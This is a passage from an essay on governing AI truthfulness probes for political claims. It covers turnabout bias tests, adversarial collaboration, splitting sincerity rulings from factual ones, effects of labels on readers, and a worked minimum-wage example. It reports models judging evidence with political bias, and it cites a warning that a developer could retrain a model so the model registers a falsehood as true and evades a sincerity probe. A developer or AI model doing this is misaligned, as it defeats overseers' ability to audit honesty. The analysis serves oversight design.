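The formula allows that a model may lean one way because that side is more often right. But testing factual recall requires an answer key, so on contested claims people will again dispute the labels. Rozado and Tetlock partly avoid this problem with turnabout tests, which present the same evidence with the political cues reversed. A fair judge should reach the same conclusion both times, whichever side is right in the wider dispute.

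Rozado's 2026 update on Manifund reports results for 30 models. The models modestly favoured material such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs when it was linked to a left-leaning rather than a right-leaning person, and more capable models did so less. The bias was larger when politics was part of the evidence, as in news articles, protesters' behaviour or data on a policy's results, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement there. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The researchers plan to give people the same tasks, which would show whether the models judge more or less consistently than the humans who might replace them.

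An auditor could run a turnabout test on a probe. The auditor would give the model the same employment figures twice, attributed first to a Republican governor's term and then to a Democratic governor's, and compare the probe's readings for "Employment rose during the governor's term". Any substantial difference would count against the probe, and nobody would have to settle a disputed fact first. Equal readings would show only that the party label made no difference in this case.

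Other researchers also measure inconsistency. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that models handle matching topics from opposing political sides differently, and uses training to reduce the gap. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) finds that leading models penalise an argument if it conflicts with the position they expect from its source. Loi calls for an "epistemic constitution", a set of explicit rules that people could challenge, governing how AI systems form and express beliefs. Such rules would help because equal treatment is not always right. One source may have a worse record than another, and the evidence may be stronger on one of two matching topics.

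### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and commit to predictions before seeing the results. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman did this in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, to examine their dispute about errors in judging probabilities. They agreed on the experiments but still interpreted the findings differently.

A ministry and its critics could design a test of a probe together. Each side would supply half of the claims, and they would agree on the wording, the probe and the threshold. Each would also write down which readings would count against its position. If the ministry lost, it could still dispute what the readings meant, but it could not easily complain that its opponents had picked a probe that suited them. The method takes time and needs both sides to agree, and a ministry that expected to lose might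 refuse. An auditor could then publish the refusal along with the proposed terms.

Tetlock has suggested using AI to test rival theories of international relations, according to Marginal Revolution's *Tetlock on Testing Grand Theories with AI* (2024). Language models would reconstruct how competing schools thought around 1990 and derive the forecasts each would have made. The models would first have to pass an ideological Turing test, which means presenting each school's views convincingly enough for its own members to accept them. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with events. However, current models were trained on text about what happened after 1990, which could influence the forecasts they attribute to each school. Forecasts about the future would avoid that problem and give officials and critics a record that neither could revise later.

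### Splitting the decision

Another option is to assign the two questions to different people. Technical evaluators would decide whether the model's answer matches what it internally represents as true. Economists, statisticians, journalists and voters would keep debating whether the claim itself is true, without a ruling to settle it.

Under this arrangement, evaluators report only on what they can test. It also avoids giving the government the power to decide what is accurate, which the First Amendment largely denies it in the United States. For now, though, evaluators would often have to report an inconclusive result, because nobody has reliable error rates for probes on political claims.

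*Truthful AI* warns that policing sincerity alone would give a developer that gains from a falsehood a reason to make its model register the falsehood as true. One way to do this would be to retrain the model on rewritten text, as Elon Musk proposed for Grok. Splitting the decision therefore works only if outsiders can also examine how the developer chose and altered its training data.

### How people read labels

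Once a label about sincerity is published, readers may take it as a correction of the facts and so confuse the two questions. In two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written it. Readers treated the label as information about accuracy, although it described only the headline's origin. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling the headline "false". A label that mentions what a model registers as true would be closer in meaning to "false" and could have a stronger effect than "AI-generated" did.

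Doubts about a model's motives also affect what people accept from it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans had a short conversation with ChatGPT, and some first read a message about possible political bias in language models. The strongest message made the conversation 28 percent less persuasive. Such messages can protect people from a slanted model but also make it harder for an accurate model to correct a misconception. A sincerity label could have the same effects, although the experiment did not test one.

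People may also reject a reliable test for bad reasons. As the statistics blogger Jessica writes in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, many people came to believe that Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, wrongly flags African, Caribbean and non-native English writers at high rates. No solid evidence supported this, and existing audits on texts by non-native speakers challenged it, but the claim began to appear in AI search results. Publishing an audit of a probe would not guarantee that people knew the audit's results.

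Evaluators can test a label on readers before using it. Suppose they show 1,000 people a correct answer about unemployment and include the label for half of them. If 80 percent of the people who don't see the label accept the figure, but only 62 percent of those who see it do, the label has reduced belief in a fact it does not address. The evaluators could reword the label or print the evidence for the figure beside it, then test again. If no version avoids the problem, they should put the probe's finding in a technical report and leave the answer unlabelled.

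### One claim under three arrangements

Suppose a government raises the minimum wage, and its labour ministry says the rise caused no job losses. Two good studies also find none, and two find small losses. A popular chatbot tells users, "The rise caused no job losses." A probe gives that answer a reading of 0.15. A year later, tax records show that the rise caused 12,000 job losses.

| | Ministry decides | Truthfulness adjudicator decides | Evaluators rule on sincerity only |
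|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | The ministry's own statement | The four studies | The chatbot's readings and its neutral answers |
| Ruling | The answer is accurate | The answer is overconfident | The answer is more certain than the model's neutral answers |
| What users see | The same answer | An answer that mentions the conflicting studies | The same answer with a label, unless the developer changes it |
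| After the tax records | The ministry must contradict itself or defend an error | The adjudicator reopens the case, but the caveated answer was reasonable at the time | The finding stands for that version of the model |

The evaluators' careful wording depends on a second score, 0.20 for "The rise cost jobs". When they asked the model neutral questions, its answers were that the studies disagreed. The model apparently registered neither claim as true, whereas a label reading "model registers otherwise" would have suggested that it secretly sided with the ministry's critics.

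The truthfulness adjudicator gives users the best result here because it improves the answer itself, but it could do so only because it judged the studies fairly. A body filled with the government's loyal appointees would probably have ruled as the ministry did. The evaluators would do less for users, but the ministry would also gain less by capturing them, since they cannot officially declare that the rise caused no job losses.

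If all four studies supported the ministry, both the ministry and the adjudicator would approve the flat answer. The evaluators might still find it insincere, perhaps because the model had learned an older view from its training text and was later trained to give the new answer. Even if they were right, their finding could lead readers to doubt a true claim.

### Matching the arrangement to the use

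Settling a disagreement requires the least authority in a private audit. The developer's staff can decide what a probe's reading means, because they can drop a mistaken finding before it affects anyone else. Outside evaluators could recheck a sample of readings in case the staff overlook unwelcome results.

Training a model on probe readings needs more outside control, even if the developer never publishes the readings, because an error would affect every user. Before training, independent evaluators should confirm that the probe works on the subjects in question. After training, they should test the model with methods not used in training. On political subjects, a politically mixed panel could review the labels and identify claims that the developer should leave out.

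Independent evaluators should make the finding behind any public label, following a plan they registered in advance. A mixed panel could help choose the claims and the wording, since its members can judge whether a label seems fair without understanding activations. The developer and the officials concerned would each need a way to appeal. If an election is too close to complete this process, the auditor could publish the reading, the official statement and the main evidence together, with a note that nobody has ruled on the disagreement.

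Only a court, or an agency whose decisions a court can fully review, should impose a fine or a ban. The case should rest on a duty that the judge can apply without settling a political dispute, such as a company's promise that its model never makes statements it registers as false. The probe's result should serve only to support other evidence. If the disputed statement came from the agency that wants to impose the penalty, another body should bring the case.
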